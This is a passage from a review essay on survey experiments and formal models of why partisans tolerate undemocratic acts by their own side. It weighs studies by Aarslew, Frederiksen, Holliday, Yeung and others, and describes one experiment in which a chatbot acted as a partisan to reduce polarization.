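Feeling threatened by the other party can mean different things, though. Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay primed the feeling by asking people to list things that made them feel threatened by the other party. One Republican might write that Democrats will raise her taxes, another that they will steal the next election. Only the second answer expresses a fear about democracy, which is the kind of fear that would give someone who cares about democracy a reason to accept an undemocratic act by her own side.

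*Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (Braley, Lenz and Adjodah, 2023) argues that people vote away democracies they value partly because of this narrower fear, that their opponents will undermine democracy first. In a survey of 1,973 American partisans, respondents were more willing to subvert democratic norms the more they thought the other party's supporters would do the same.

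On its own, that finding has the same weakness as the correlation between dislike and norms. People may assume that others are as unscrupulous as they are, or accuse their opponents to excuse themselves. So in two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, Braley and colleagues told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than the partisans had thought. Participants became more committed to those norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

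Participants in Broockman and colleagues' fifth survey also learned that they had misjudged the other party, but the corrections were about its members' backgrounds and policy views, and support for democratic norms did not change. If Braley and colleagues' result is sound, the comparison suggests that voters need to learn about their opponents' respect for the rules before their own support for democratic norms will rise. Learning that their opponents are more moderate or more ordinary than they imagined is not enough. In the formula, information about respect for the rules lowers *q* and leaves *D* roughly unchanged.

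The result on voting is less certain than the result on attitudes. An earlier version of the paper, *The Subversion Dilemma*, claimed only that partisans "may" change how they vote once their fears subside. The finding is promising but disputed, as Dias and colleagues argued in 2024 that correcting misperceptions about opponents is not an effective treatment for antidemocratic attitudes.

Even if the result holds up, the treatment is limited because its corrections described ordinary voters, not politicians. A Pole who learned that most Law and Justice supporters value free elections would still have had good reason to worry about what the party's leaders were doing to the courts. The treatment reassures people only where their fears are exaggerated, and accurate information could raise *q* if the other party's politicians really have broken the rules.

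### What interventions have achieved

Several teams have tried to reduce both hostility and support for violations, and have found hostility much easier to reduce. Voelkel and colleagues (2023) used three treatments already shown to reduce dislike. They corrected people's mistaken beliefs about the other party, asked them to think about friendships across party lines, and showed them warm encounters between members of the two parties. People liked their opponents more afterwards, but their support for democratic norms did not increase.

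The same group then organized a much larger contest, published in 2024, to test 25 treatments designed by academics and campaigners. About 32,000 Americans received either one of the treatments or none. Most treatments reduced dislike of the other party, and the most effective ones introduced people to likable members of that party or stressed an identity that both parties share. Only some treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices. The most effective of these corrected people's beliefs about their opponents' views or warned that American democracy could collapse.

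So the treatments that reduced dislike most were not the ones that reduced support for undemocratic practices most, which we would not expect if dislike were the main cause of that support. The success of the corrections also fits Braley and colleagues' account of fear. The success of the warning is harder to reconcile with Frederiksen's ten-country experiment, where a similar warning had little effect. But Frederiksen's participants were judging politicians, while the American contest measured support for practices, and a person may become more principled in general and still make an exception for her own candidate.

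A more recent experiment used a chatbot to change how partisans feel about each other. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with the chatbot in September 2025. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, was randomly assigned to play a supporter of the participant's own party or of the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant. In human conversation, people from the other party tend to disagree, which makes it hard to tell whether their party or their opinion is responsible for any effect.

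The conversations lasted up to four exchanges. Kim and colleagues expected them to have the most effect when the chatbot surprised the participant, as when a Republican chatbot agreed with a Democrat about tariffs. The table compares three kinds of conversation with the most familiar kind, in which a chatbot from the participant's own party agreed with her. Before the conversations, the average gap in warmth towards the two parties was 47.5 points.

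| Chatbot's role | Change in the gap immediately afterwards | Change at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −1.2 |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.6 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −1.7 |

None of the later figures is distinguishable from zero. The −3.0 in the last row is also doubtful, because it disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at participants who had understood which side of the issue the chatbot was on.

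Participants mainly warmed to the other party when a chatbot from that party agreed with them, and mainly cooled towards their own party when its chatbot disagreed with them. Both changes narrowed the gap, but none of the conversations changed participants' willingness to justify undemocratic practices or violence on behalf of their party, either immediately or a month later. In principle, reducing polarization by making people think less of their own party might still have weakened their loyalty to a politician who breaks the rules, but the experiment found no sign of this.

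Kim and colleagues warn that there was little room for improvement, because few answers went above 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. The change in hostility was also small, which makes any effect on support for undemocratic practices hard to detect. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that each point of hostility added 0.2 points to that support, which would be a substantial effect over the whole scale. Reducing hostility by 5.3 points would then lower support by only about 1 point. With some 500 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by 15 points, the margin of error would be nearly 2 points either way, so the researchers could easily miss the effect. This experiment therefore adds less than it may seem to. The stronger evidence against dislike as the cause is still Broockman and colleagues' work, which had far more participants.

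Participants also liked the useful conversations less. They were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion, and they trusted AI less after talking to any of the others. Few people would choose one of the useful conversations outside a paid survey, let alone repeat it often enough for the effect to last.

### What causes tolerance, and what merely accompanies it

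The firmest causal finding is that people tolerate undemocratic acts more when their own party is responsible. This comes from experiments that assigned the party at random, such as Bor and Mazepus's. But a voter can use the party label to infer which policies she will get, which people will win, and perhaps whose motives she can trust. The experiments show that some of these inferences affect tolerance, but not which ones.

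Dislike of the other party is probably not the main cause of this tolerance, at least in the United States. The two go together because people who loathe their opponents usually also disagree with them about policy, identify strongly with their own party and expect the worst if they lose. When experiments reduce only this dislike, Americans tolerate undemocratic acts about as much as before. The results from Britain and Poland suggest that this may not be true in every democracy, and nobody has shown how years of rising hostility affect tolerance.

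Fear that the other party will undermine democracy is a more likely cause than hostility towards that party, because in some experiments, changing what people believed about their opponents' respect for democracy changed their own respect for it. A politician who wants to break the rules can exploit this fear by accusing the other party of planning to break them first, and his supporters can then back him in the belief that they are defending democracy.

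Accusations of this kind worked poorly in Bor and Mazepus's experiments, perhaps because people who have already heard hundreds of them are little affected by one more. By the same reasoning, a single reassuring message from a researcher is unlikely to protect a voter for long if her party's leaders keep telling her that the other side will cheat.

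## Do these experiments overstate or understate tolerance?

An experiment overstates tolerance if it records less punishment than a real politician would suffer for the same act, and understates it if it records more. Some critics think the experiments overstate tolerance because a vote is too crude a measure to pick up partisans' anger at their own side. Others have found that people judge an invented politician more strictly than a real one they already support, which would lead the experiments to understate tolerance.

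### Voters can be angry and still not switch

In a forced choice, a voter can punish her own party's candidate only by choosing his opponent. If the violation appalls her but she finds the other party worse, she will still choose her own candidate, and researchers will record no punishment.

*How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments* (Aarslew 2026) reports three experiments with about 8,800 Americans that measured people's feelings about the parties as well as their votes. In the first, run around New Year 2022 with some 5,000 people, respondents imagined that one of the two parties had just won an election in their state. Depending on the version they read, the party had won fairly, had won by spreading misinformation, or had won through mail-in ballot fraud based on a real case in North Carolina. The text left no doubt about what had happened. Respondents then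 said how supportive they felt of each party and how they would vote if the same candidates ran again in two years.

When respondents' own party had cheated, votes for the other party rose by 6.4 percentage points. Attachment to their own party fell by 28 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and warmth towards the other party rose by 8 points. When the other party had cheated, respondents liked it 16 points less and their own party 7 points more.

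The 28 is the average change on a rating scale, while the 6.4 is a share of voters. To see how they fit together, suppose a voter rates her own party 85 and the other party 25. After the cheating, she rates them 57 and 33. Her preference has shrunk from 60 points to 24, but she still votes for her own party. Only people who were close to indifferent switch parties, as in Graham and Svolik's model.

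Aarslew also let respondents vote for an independent, and most partisans who abandoned their own candidate did that instead of voting for the other party. The cheating party therefore lost more votes than the other party gained. An experiment that forces a choice between two candidates can't measure these votes for an independent. In a real election, each one would reduce the candidate's lead by one vote, the same as an abstention and half as much as a vote for the opponent.

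The second experiment, with about 1,800 people in September 2022, replaced the ballot fraud with gerrymandering, the redrawing of electoral districts to a party's own advantage. Votes for the other party rose by only 2 points, compared with 6 for misinformation. Attachment fell by 4.4 points, and feelings towards the other party did not clearly change. The text never said the redistricting was illegitimate, so some respondents may have seen nothing wrong with it. In a 2025 YouGov poll cited by Aarslew, 66 percent of Republican voters approved of their party's plans to redraw districts for the 2026 elections, and 11 percent disapproved.

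Aarslew concludes that partisans do not ignore cheating or want to win by any means. That is fair for blatant cheating, but the 28-point fall probably exaggerates how much loyalty a party would lose. He asked people how supportive they would feel "based on the text you just read", which invites a reaction to the story. They answered moments after reading it, and he describes the results as immediate reactions. However, a different measure, of how strongly people identify with their party, gave similar results in the second experiment. He also cites research showing that fewer Republicans displayed their party identity on Twitter after the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, and that the decline lasted.

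The vote is still the right thing to measure for the theory of self-enforcing democracy, because a politician can stay in office without his supporters' affection if he keeps their votes. Weaker attachment might hurt him later if fewer people donate, volunteer or turn out, and Aarslew suggests that repeated violations could gradually erode a party's base. His experiments did not test this, because each respondent read about only one election.

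### An average loss is not a majority verdict

Many of the headline figures are average marginal component effects (AMCEs). In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) object that political scientists often take these averages to show what most people want. They prove that an AMCE can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, even if every respondent chooses rationally.

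In an invented case with 100 voters, one candidate in each contest wants to remove hostile judges and the other does not. Forty voters hate the idea and always reject the candidate who proposes it. The other 60 mildly like it but care more about taxes, with 30 wanting them lower and 30 wanting them higher. A computer assigns each candidate's tax policy at random, so the candidates agree on taxes in half of the contests.

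| Votes for the violator | Candidates agree on taxes | Candidates disagree on taxes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 40 who hate the idea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From the 60 who mildly like it | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 45 |

The candidate who attacks judges averages 45 of the 100 votes, 5 fewer than he would without the attack. A researcher could report that voters punish attacks on judges, even though 60 of the 100 prefer the candidate who attacks them when the candidates are otherwise the same. His average still falls because the other 40 vote against him in every contest, while the 60 vote based on the attack only when the candidates agree on taxes.

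The same table shows why the choice of candidate profiles matters. The violation would lose the candidate 20 points if real candidates always disagreed about taxes, but gain him 10 if they always agreed. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) therefore recommend weighting profiles by how often voters meet them, instead of weighting every combination equally.

Graham and Svolik did something similar when they discarded unrealistic contests, and the violator's loss fell from 11.7 points to 3.5. Disagreement between the candidates therefore protected the violator in their data, whereas it hurts him in the invented example. The results differ because the 40 voters in the example would give up any tax policy to protect the courts, and few of Graham and Svolik's respondents would. We can't tell whether the average overstates or understates tolerance without knowing how voters rank their priorities.

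*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* defends the AMCE because it measures how a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, regardless of how much voters differ or how strongly they feel. This is right, and a politician deciding whether to break a rule would want to know that number. The violator in the example does average 45 votes.

But a politician wants to win, and a violation can lower his expected vote share without lowering his chance of winning. The violator beats his opponent 60–40 whenever they agree on taxes and loses 30–70 whenever they don't, so he wins half of his contests with or without the violation. Contests between an undemocratic co-partisan and a democratic out-partisan reveal the most about tolerance. In Frederiksen's five-country experiment, the co-partisan won these by about 32 percentage points, as Aarslew notes.

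### Mild acts, stated as plain facts

Researchers also decide which violations people read about, and many have chosen mild ones. Krishnarajan, for example, included a restriction on senators' campaigning near hospitals. Aarslew thinks acts like this may be too subtle to provoke voters, although they are undemocratic in principle. An experiment built on such acts will make people look more tolerant than they would be of a stolen election. In Aarslew's work, attachment fell about six times as far after blatant cheating as after gerrymandering. Ethics and realism limit how severe the violations in an experiment can be, though.

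The way experiments describe a violation leads them to understate tolerance. Respondents read an undisputed statement that a candidate said or did something, while voters in a real election hear about it from a journalist or a rival whom they may not believe.

Aarslew tested this in his third experiment, with about 2,000 people in late 2022. They read a mock news article from Fox News or MSNBC about a congressional election that their own party had won in a closely divided state. In half of the articles, the party had gerrymandered the districts. Fox was the friendly source for Republicans and MSNBC for Democrats.

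When the friendly channel reported the gerrymandering, votes for the other party rose by 3 points and attachment fell by 4. When the unfriendly channel reported it in otherwise identical words, votes did not change and attachment fell by about half as much, a drop that could be due to chance. Aarslew calls the evidence suggestive because the difference between the two channels was statistically significant only for votes. About 31 percent of respondents could not remember which channel they had read, so the source may matter more when people notice it.

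Excuses added little support in the experiments by Bor and Mazepus, so leaders may gain more by persuading supporters to distrust reports of an undemocratic act than by persuading them that the act was right.

### People support real violations more than invented ones

Unlike invented candidates, Donald Trump and Viktor Orbán had millions of admirers before they broke any particular rule, and their supporters had heard years of argument about what they did. *Udemokratisk adfærd fra den virkelige verden* ("Undemocratic behavior from the real world"), a Danish-language article by Frederiksen, Le Corre Juratic and two colleagues (2026), examines how much this matters.

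A 2024 survey had 17,148 respondents across the United States, Hungary, Poland, Brazil, Mexico and India. Half read about something that a leader or party in their country had actually done. Americans read about Donald Trump's refusal to accept defeat, and Brazilians about Jair Bolsonaro's. Hungarians, Poles and Mexicans read about governments that had changed the electoral system to suit themselves, and Indians about Narendra Modi's attempts to restrict the opposition. The other half read about a future party leader who made false claims of election fraud or manipulated the electoral system. All respondents then rated how strongly they opposed or supported the behavior on a four-point scale.

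| Country | Percent opposed to the real violation | Percent opposed to a hypothetical one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 24.8 | 36.5 | 11.7 |
| Poland | 39.2 | 77.8 | 38.6 |
| Mexico | 41.9 | 62.1 | 20.2 |
| Brazil | 58.9 | 71.4 | 12.5 |
| United States | 59.9 | 64.2 | 4.3 |
| Hungary | 64.4 | 71.8 | 7.4 |
| All six | 47.5 | 63.7 | 16.2 |

These totals are not fully comparable, because the hypothetical violator came from either of the country's two largest parties, while the real one always came from the same party. Frederiksen and colleagues therefore also compared supporters of the real politician with supporters of the same party who had read about an invented future leader of that party. Bolsonaro's voters overwhelmingly supported his real claims of fraud, but most opposed such claims from a future leader of his party. Giving an invented politician a party label does not reproduce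 people's loyalty to a leader they know.

The small American difference may hide a larger one among Trump's supporters. In every country except India, supporters of the real politician mostly backed what he had done and opponents mostly rejected it. The two groups differed less when the politician was hypothetical, so naming a real one can widen the gap between them without changing the national total much.

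Some of the gap may come from the wording. In the Brazilian texts, independent observers said all the votes in the hypothetical election had been counted properly. In the real case, observers were only "skeptical" of Bolsonaro's claims, although the text added that the highest electoral court had approved his rival's victory. The hypothetical loser also lost by a wider margin. Frederiksen and colleagues accept that such details may have had some influence but doubt they could explain differences this large. That is probably right for Poland and Mexico, but less certain for the United States.

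Hungarians condemned attacks on judges in Wunsch and Gessler's survey and then re-elected Orbán. The use of invented leaders cannot be the only reason they seemed intolerant of undemocratic acts, because the Hungarian results show that nearly two-thirds opposed even Orbán's actual changes to the electoral rules.

Opinions about real violations were also more stable. When the researchers asked some of the same people the same question about six months later, the correlation between their two answers (1 would mean perfect consistency) was 0.64 for real violations and 0.43 for hypothetical ones. Many people seem to form their opinions of hypothetical violations only when asked.

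Opinions about real violations were more settled than opinions about hypothetical ones, but they were also easier to change. In the second survey, which left out India, some respondents read that most of their fellow citizens disliked such behavior, along with typical arguments against it. Hungarians, for example, read that 75 percent disliked changing electoral institutions for one's own advantage. This raised opposition to the real violations by 5 points and made people 4 points less likely to say they would vote for the politician or party responsible. It did not raise opposition to hypothetical violations. One explanation is that so many people already opposed the hypothetical acts that there was little room for an increase. Another is that answers about those acts were too unstable for a small effect to show.

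The result is encouraging but has two weaknesses. The researchers found no effect in the United States, though they had too few respondents in each country to be sure. The percentages in the messages also came from answers about hypothetical violations, and in Poland and Mexico most people had not opposed the real ones. Frederiksen and colleagues acknowledge that they presented their earlier results selectively. A campaigner using the same message against a popular leader might find that most people side with the leader.

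Invented candidates are still useful in these experiments. If one group reads about an undemocratic act by Trump and another about a democratic act by Kamala Harris, researchers can't separate the effect of the act from the effect of the person. Invented candidates are better for estimating how many votes a candidate loses over a violation, and real ones are better for finding out how many people support a violation that has happened. Researchers shouldn't use a figure from a study of invented candidates to estimate support for a real violation. The 16-point difference is in approval, so it can't be subtracted from an estimated loss of votes.

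### Careless answers and neutral ones

Surveys that ask directly about undemocratic acts can also overstate support because some respondents click without reading. Suppose 5 percent of attentive respondents agree with closing the other party's polling stations, and a fifth of the sample answers at random on a five-point scale. Two of the five options count as agreement, so 40 percent of the random responders appear to agree. Measured support is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 percent, more than double the rate among attentive respondents.

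In *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this error from an American survey. They questioned 64,000 people, 1,000 a week, between September 2022 and October 2023, and dropped the roughly three in ten who failed a simple attention check, leaving 45,095. Each violation they asked about favored the respondent's own party.

| Statement or act | Percent in support |
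|---|---|
| The government should be able to censor media that mostly attack my party | 18.5 |
| In a disputed election, my party's politicians should put the party before election rules and the Constitution | 15.7 |
| My party's officials should sometimes consider ignoring rulings by judges whom the other party's presidents appointed | 12.2 |
| My party should cut polling stations in areas that support the other party | 8.4 |
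| Violence against the other party, from throwing rocks at protesters to murder | 3.0 to 1.7 |

Democrats and Republicans differed by at most 5.2 points on any of the four violations. Most people who supported any violation supported only one, and different people chose different ones, so Holliday and colleagues found no sign of general support for undemocratic government. Yet partisans overestimated their opponents' support for violations, in some cases by a factor of four or five. Inflated poll results could strengthen the fear that the other side will break the rules first.

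Holliday and colleagues did not measure how much inattention inflated support in their own survey. They relied on earlier work by Westwood and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that researchers had overstated American support for political violence. Removing inattentive respondents may also remove some people who really do tolerate undemocratic acts. Estimated support for ignoring court rulings was 22 percent among respondents aged 25 and 7 percent among those aged 65. If young or uninterested people fail attention checks more often, the remaining sample will be less tolerant than the public.

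In candidate-choice experiments, careless answers also make voters look more tolerant than they are, because someone who clicks at random chooses the violator half the time, whatever he has done. If a violation lowers a candidate's vote share by 10 points among attentive respondents and a fifth of the sample clicks at random, the measured loss is 8 points. Random clicking also makes partisans look less loyal than they are, because half of those clicks go to the other party.

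How researchers code answers matters at least as much as attention. Holliday and colleagues counted only "agree" and "strongly agree" as support and grouped neutral respondents with those who opposed the violation. *Why neutrality isn't neutral when it comes to democracy*, published in The Conversation, disputes this grouping. It reports that only people who explicitly oppose undemocratic practices vote against candidates who endorse them. Nearly two-thirds of Americans are neutral towards or supportive of at least one such practice.

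The researchers infer that a clear majority will tolerate a politician who undermines democracy. This inference is too strong, because a person who has no opinion about one practice may strongly oppose all the others, and the share who are neutral about at least one practice grows as the list gets longer. But the researchers are right that neutral voters matter, because a politician does not need his supporters to approve of a violation if they are willing to ignore it.

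Different wording also helps explain why two surveys of Americans seem to disagree. In Holliday and colleagues' survey, only 15.7 percent thought politicians should put party before election rules when a candidate questions a result. In Frederiksen and colleagues' survey, about 40 percent did not oppose Trump's actual attempt to do so. The four-point scale had no neutral option, which forced undecided people to take a side. Also, a Republican who believes the 2020 election was stolen can condemn putting party before the rules and still support Trump, because he thinks Trump was defending them.

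This also means that the wide gap Holliday and colleagues see between an undemocratic elite and a democratic public is probably narrower than it looks. Only 19.8 percent of Republican respondents put party before the rules, whereas 139 of the 211 House Republicans who voted on certifying the 2020 election, or 66 percent, voted to sustain objections to the result. Respondents with an election-denying representative were no more likely than others to put party first. But the respondents were answering a question about a principle, while the representatives were voting on a case that many of their supporters saw differently.

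### Choices that cost nothing

A respondent who abandons her party in a survey does not have to live under the other party afterwards, so she can act on principle without giving up a tax cut or a Supreme Court seat. She may also want to look good to the researcher. Both reasons would lead experiments to understate tolerance.

There is little direct evidence that people give answers just to look good. In his second experiment, Aarslew measured how much respondents generally adjust what they say to please others. He found that those who do so more were no more likely to punish their party.

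Hypothetical choices also remove the risk of staying loyal. In a real election, a partisan who sticks with a violator risks living under him. In a survey, she can cheer for her side without that risk, and some people enjoy doing so. Because surveys remove the consequences of both defecting and staying loyal, whether they overstate or understate tolerance depends on which consequences voters would take more seriously in real life.

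People who say they would leave their party may not do so. Coppock, Green and Porter (2026) asked partisans to imagine events that favored the other party, and 12 percent said they would switch parties, compared with 5 percent of those who imagined that things stayed as they were. The respondents' party loyalties, measured afterwards, had not changed, which is unsurprising because the events had not happened. Coppock and colleagues take the answers as a sign that extraordinary events could shift people's loyalties, but only a real event could show whether people do what they predict.

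Aarslew defends hypothetical scenarios by citing earlier research in which people answered the same way whether or not they knew the situation was made up. This does not conflict with the six-country results, because replacing a familiar leader with a stranger changes people's answers a great deal even if calling a story hypothetical changes them little.

### Which errors matter most

The best-documented error comes from using invented politicians, and it is large in several countries. Experiments therefore probably understate how much voters tolerate from leaders they already support. They may overstate tolerance of blatant cheating by a politician nobody is attached to, because most experiments test milder acts and some respondents aren't paying attention. Estimating the combined effect of these errors requires evidence from real elections.

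| Feature of the studies | Likely effect on the estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents can punish only by voting for the opponent | Overstates tolerance | Good: Aarslew found large drops in attachment with few switched votes, and most deserters chose an independent |
| Candidates and platforms appear in random combinations | Understates tolerance in typical party contests | Moderate: Graham and Svolik's loss fell from 11.7 to 3.5 points, but the last figure is imprecise |
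| Readers treat an AMCE as a majority preference | Either direction | Mathematical proof that it can happen; no count of how often it does |
| Violations are mild | Overstates tolerance of severe ones | Good: Aarslew found much weaker reactions to gerrymandering than to blatant cheating |
| The text states the violation as an undisputed fact | Understates tolerance | Suggestive: Fox News and MSNBC test |
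| The politician is invented | Understates tolerance of popular leaders | Good: 63.7 percent opposed hypothetical violations and 47.5 percent real ones |
| Some respondents answer carelessly | Overstates tolerance | Good in principle; the size varies between surveys |
| Researchers count neutral answers as opposition | Understates tolerance | Moderate: neutral people did not punish candidates |
| Respondents want to look good | Understates tolerance | Weak: Aarslew found no sign of it |
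| Neither loyalty nor defection has consequences | Unknown | No direct test in these studies |

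## Does it matter whether violations come gradually or all at once?

In most candidate-choice experiments, respondents see one violation and cast one vote. Leaders who weaken democracy usually commit many violations over several years. A voter who stays loyal after the first may leave after the third, but researchers who tested only her response to the first would classify her as tolerant.

In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) makes this criticism of earlier research and also objects that the invented candidates are mostly still seeking office, whereas the theory of self-enforcing democracy is about whether citizens will remove an incumbent. Respondents who vote for a candidate with a bad record may hope the candidate will behave better once elected.

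### Waiting to see what a leader wants

A single act often has an innocent explanation. A governor who bars election offices from taking private donations may want to make voting harder, or he may worry about donors' influence. His supporters can't tell which from that act alone, but they can look at what he does next for evidence of his motive.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her governor is a would-be autocrat, and she will vote to remove him once that chance passes 50 percent. He then commits a series of mild violations, each of which an autocrat is twice as likely to commit as an ordinary politician. The odds that he is an autocrat start at 1 to 9 and double each time, so her estimate rises to 18, 31, 47 and then 64 percent, and she turns against him at the fourth violation. If he had begun with a violation that an autocrat is ten times as likely to commit, the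 odds would have jumped to 10 to 9, or 53 percent, and she would have turned against him after that first violation.

She cares about democracy equally in both cases. But after the first mild violation, she votes exactly like a partisan who is sure the governor is an autocrat and prefers his policies anyway, so no one can tell from that vote alone which kind of voter she is.

### Should a would-be autocrat start small or start big?

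*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models this uncertainty. A leader proposes to loosen some limit on his power, such as the courts' ability to strike down laws. He may be an ideologue, who wants more freedom only so that he can change policy, or a closet autocrat, who also wants power for its own sake. Voters have to decide whether to keep him before they know which he is.

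Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, give a simplified version. Let *x* be the voter's ideal policy, *r* the size of the reform and *a* the probability that the leader is a closet autocrat. A larger reform lets him move policy further, and both kinds of leader go as far as they can, which puts policy at *r*. If the voter keeps him, her expected payoff is

−(*r* − *x*)² − *ar*²

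The first part is her loss from a policy that differs from her ideal. The second is the damage an autocrat would do with the new powers, multiplied by the chance that he is one. A challenger would leave policy at 0, which gives her −*x*². When we multiply out the squares, she keeps the leader as long as

*r* ≤ 2*x* / (1 + *a*)

A voter at *x* = 0.4 who sees a 10 percent risk of autocracy accepts a reform of up to 0.73, but if she sees a 60 percent risk, her limit falls to 0.5. A closet autocrat can stay within the limit by proposing what an ideologue would, and the voter learns which he is only when he uses the powers. Voters can therefore bring about backsliding while sincerely opposing it. In the model, an autocrat does better to open with a step that an honest radical might also take. Yeung gives the example of a bill that lets a state legislature review the counting of ballots, which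 could later help it reject a result it dislikes.

Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland supports the model. Chiopris and Nalepa (2024), in *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability*, describe an experiment around the 2019 Polish elections in which uncertainty about a leader's aims made people more willing to re-elect a leader who was making sweeping changes. They found this effect among citizens with less experience of democratic rule, so uncertainty may protect a leader less where voters have lived under democracy for longer.

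The opposite strategy is to begin with a severe challenge and then back off. Grillo and Prato (2021), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, argue that this can make a leader more popular, because people judge him against what they had come to expect. In their model, a citizen's material payoff is

*u* = θ(1 + *e*) − *e*

where θ is how much she likes the direction of the leader's policies, and *e* is how far he goes against democratic norms, from 0 (he leaves them alone) to 1 (he goes all the way). Her satisfaction also includes relief or disappointment:

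satisfaction = *u* + *k*(*u* − the *u* she expected)

She supports him if the total is at least zero. Suppose a citizen has θ = 0.2 and *k* = 1. If the leader never challenges democracy, her satisfaction is 0.2. If he does challenge it, she thinks he is equally likely to carry the challenge out in full, which would give her −0.6, or to retreat to *e* = 0.3, which would give her −0.04. She therefore expects −0.32. When he retreats, she feels relief worth 0.28, which raises her satisfaction to 0.24. She is slightly happier with him than if he had respected democracy from the start, even though he has left her worse off.

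This strategy only works if voters have reason to fear the worst, so Grillo and Prato expect it where parties have weak programs and nobody is sure what the leader believes. They also reach the unusual conclusion that polarization should make challenges to democracy rarer but more severe. Committed partisans barely change their support whatever the leader does, so he gains little from their relief if he holds back and loses little by going all the way.

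Their best illustration is Boris Johnson's five-week suspension of the British Parliament in 2019. Polls found 46 percent of the public against it and 30 percent in favor, and Johnson's net approval fell from −7 in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, and he promised to obey. His net approval soon returned to its July level and reached +2 by the end of October. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's ratings followed a similar course after his party had the 2019 Istanbul mayoral election annulled, lost the rerun and accepted the result. These polls fit the theory but can't establish it, because Brexit dominated British politics that autumn and Johnson's ratings could have recovered for reasons unrelated to relief.

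### Six violations, with a vote after each

Yeung surveyed 4,234 Americans in January 2024 to test how the order of violations affects voters. Respondents first read that voters in many states can hold a recall election to remove a governor before his term ends. They then read about an invented governor of their own state, who shared their party and views on taxes, education funding, immigration and marijuana. Independents got a governor from a randomly chosen party.

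The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to recall him. Three of the four groups saw the same six violations, listed below, in different orders. Yeung ranked the violations using an earlier survey in which 1,568 people rated their harm to democracy from 0 to 100.

| Rank | What the governor did |
|---|---|
| 1 (most severe) | Proposed abolishing the bipartisan election commission, to give his party more control over elections |
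| 2 | Signed new district boundaries that gave his party extra seats despite a decline in the polls |
| 3 | Ruled by executive order when the other party's legislators did not pass laws he wanted |
| 4 | Banned rallies by the other party's extremists in the state capital |
| 5 | Supervised police investigations of politicians and their associates |
| 6 (least severe) | Barred election officials from accepting money from non-partisan organizations that help run elections |

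One group saw the violations from mildest to most severe, another from most severe to mildest, and a third in the mixed order 3, 4, 2, 5, 1, 6. The fourth group's governor took six controversial actions that broke no democratic rules, such as vetoing a bill, delaying the budget or serving constituents badly.

When the governor started with the most severe violation, 52 percent of respondents on his own side voted to recall him immediately, and 68 percent had done so at least once by the second violation. When he started with the mildest, the figures were 30 and 46 percent.

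Yeung summarizes the whole sequence with hazard ratios, which compare groups by how likely people who have not yet voted for recall are to do so at the next opportunity. A ratio of 1.37 means that these people are 37 percent more likely to vote for recall than those whose governor committed no violations.

| Order | Hazard ratio (95 percent interval) | Percent who voted for recall at least once in six votes |
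|---|---|---|
| Mildest first | 1.37 (1.24 to 1.52) | 81 to 82 |
| Mixed | 1.43 (1.29 to 1.59) | 81 to 82 |
| Most severe first | 1.81 (1.63 to 2.01) | 81 to 82 |
| No violations | 1 (baseline) | 60 |

Overall, respondents who saw the most severe violation first were 32 percent more likely to vote for recall at any given point than those who saw the mildest first (interval 20 to 45 percent). But the gap was wide at the beginning and had closed by the sixth vote, so escalating from mild to severe delayed punishment without preventing it.

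Yeung had predicted that the governor would do best by escalating gradually, but this worked no better than the mixed order. A leader may be able to avoid a backlash just by not starting with his worst act.

### How much of this is about the order?

These results don't show an advantage to starting with the most severe violation, but they don't closely test Grillo and Prato's theory. In the theory, the leader makes a threat and then retreats from it, whereas Yeung's governor went on to commit five more violations. Respondents also had little reason to feel relieved when the later acts were milder, since people in the earlier survey had rated the most severe act at 68 and the mildest at 50.

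The gap after the first act shows that people punish a worse violation more. It can't be an effect of order, because respondents had seen only one act. To learn whether earlier violations change how people react to later ones, we would have to compare reactions to the same act among people who had seen different violations before it. Yeung suggests that a severe first act may put people on guard, or that people may keep a running total of violations and turn against the governor once it passes some limit. The running total explains the results more simply, since a governor who starts with the worst acts reaches any limit sooner, and everyone had seen the same six acts by the end.

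Of the 497 respondents who kept the governor after the most severe violation, 164 voted to recall him after the next one. This could mean that they were waiting to learn his intentions, as Yeung thinks, or that they minded the second act more.

### Most people turned on the governor, but many did so without a violation

Yeung concludes that most Americans would eventually remove an undemocratic governor of their own party, and that earlier experiments were too pessimistic. Between 81 and 82 percent of participants voted at least once to recall an undemocratic governor, but 60 percent did so even when the governor had done nothing undemocratic, so the violations raised the total by about 21 points.

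The counting method also raises the totals. A respondent was counted as having turned against the governor after a single vote for recall, even if she voted to keep him in every later round. Someone with a 10 percent chance of voting for recall each time would have a 47 percent chance of doing so at least once in six votes. This affects all four groups, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the totals.

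American recall elections give another reason to doubt the totals. Every respondent in the experiment shared the governor's party or policies. A real governor would also face the votes of nearly all his opponents. If his supporters made up 55 percent of the electorate and all his opponents voted against him, he would lose once about one in eleven supporters joined them. Yet Scott Walker of Wisconsin and Gavin Newsom of California both survived recall elections. Yeung accepts that an experiment with an invented governor may overstate how willing people are to punish a politician they feel attached to.

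Two features of the design made punishment especially easy. The recall vote was always available and fair, even as the governor redrew districts and tried to take over the election commission. Respondents could also remove him without choosing anyone from the other party, and could imagine a more law-abiding member of their own party taking his place.

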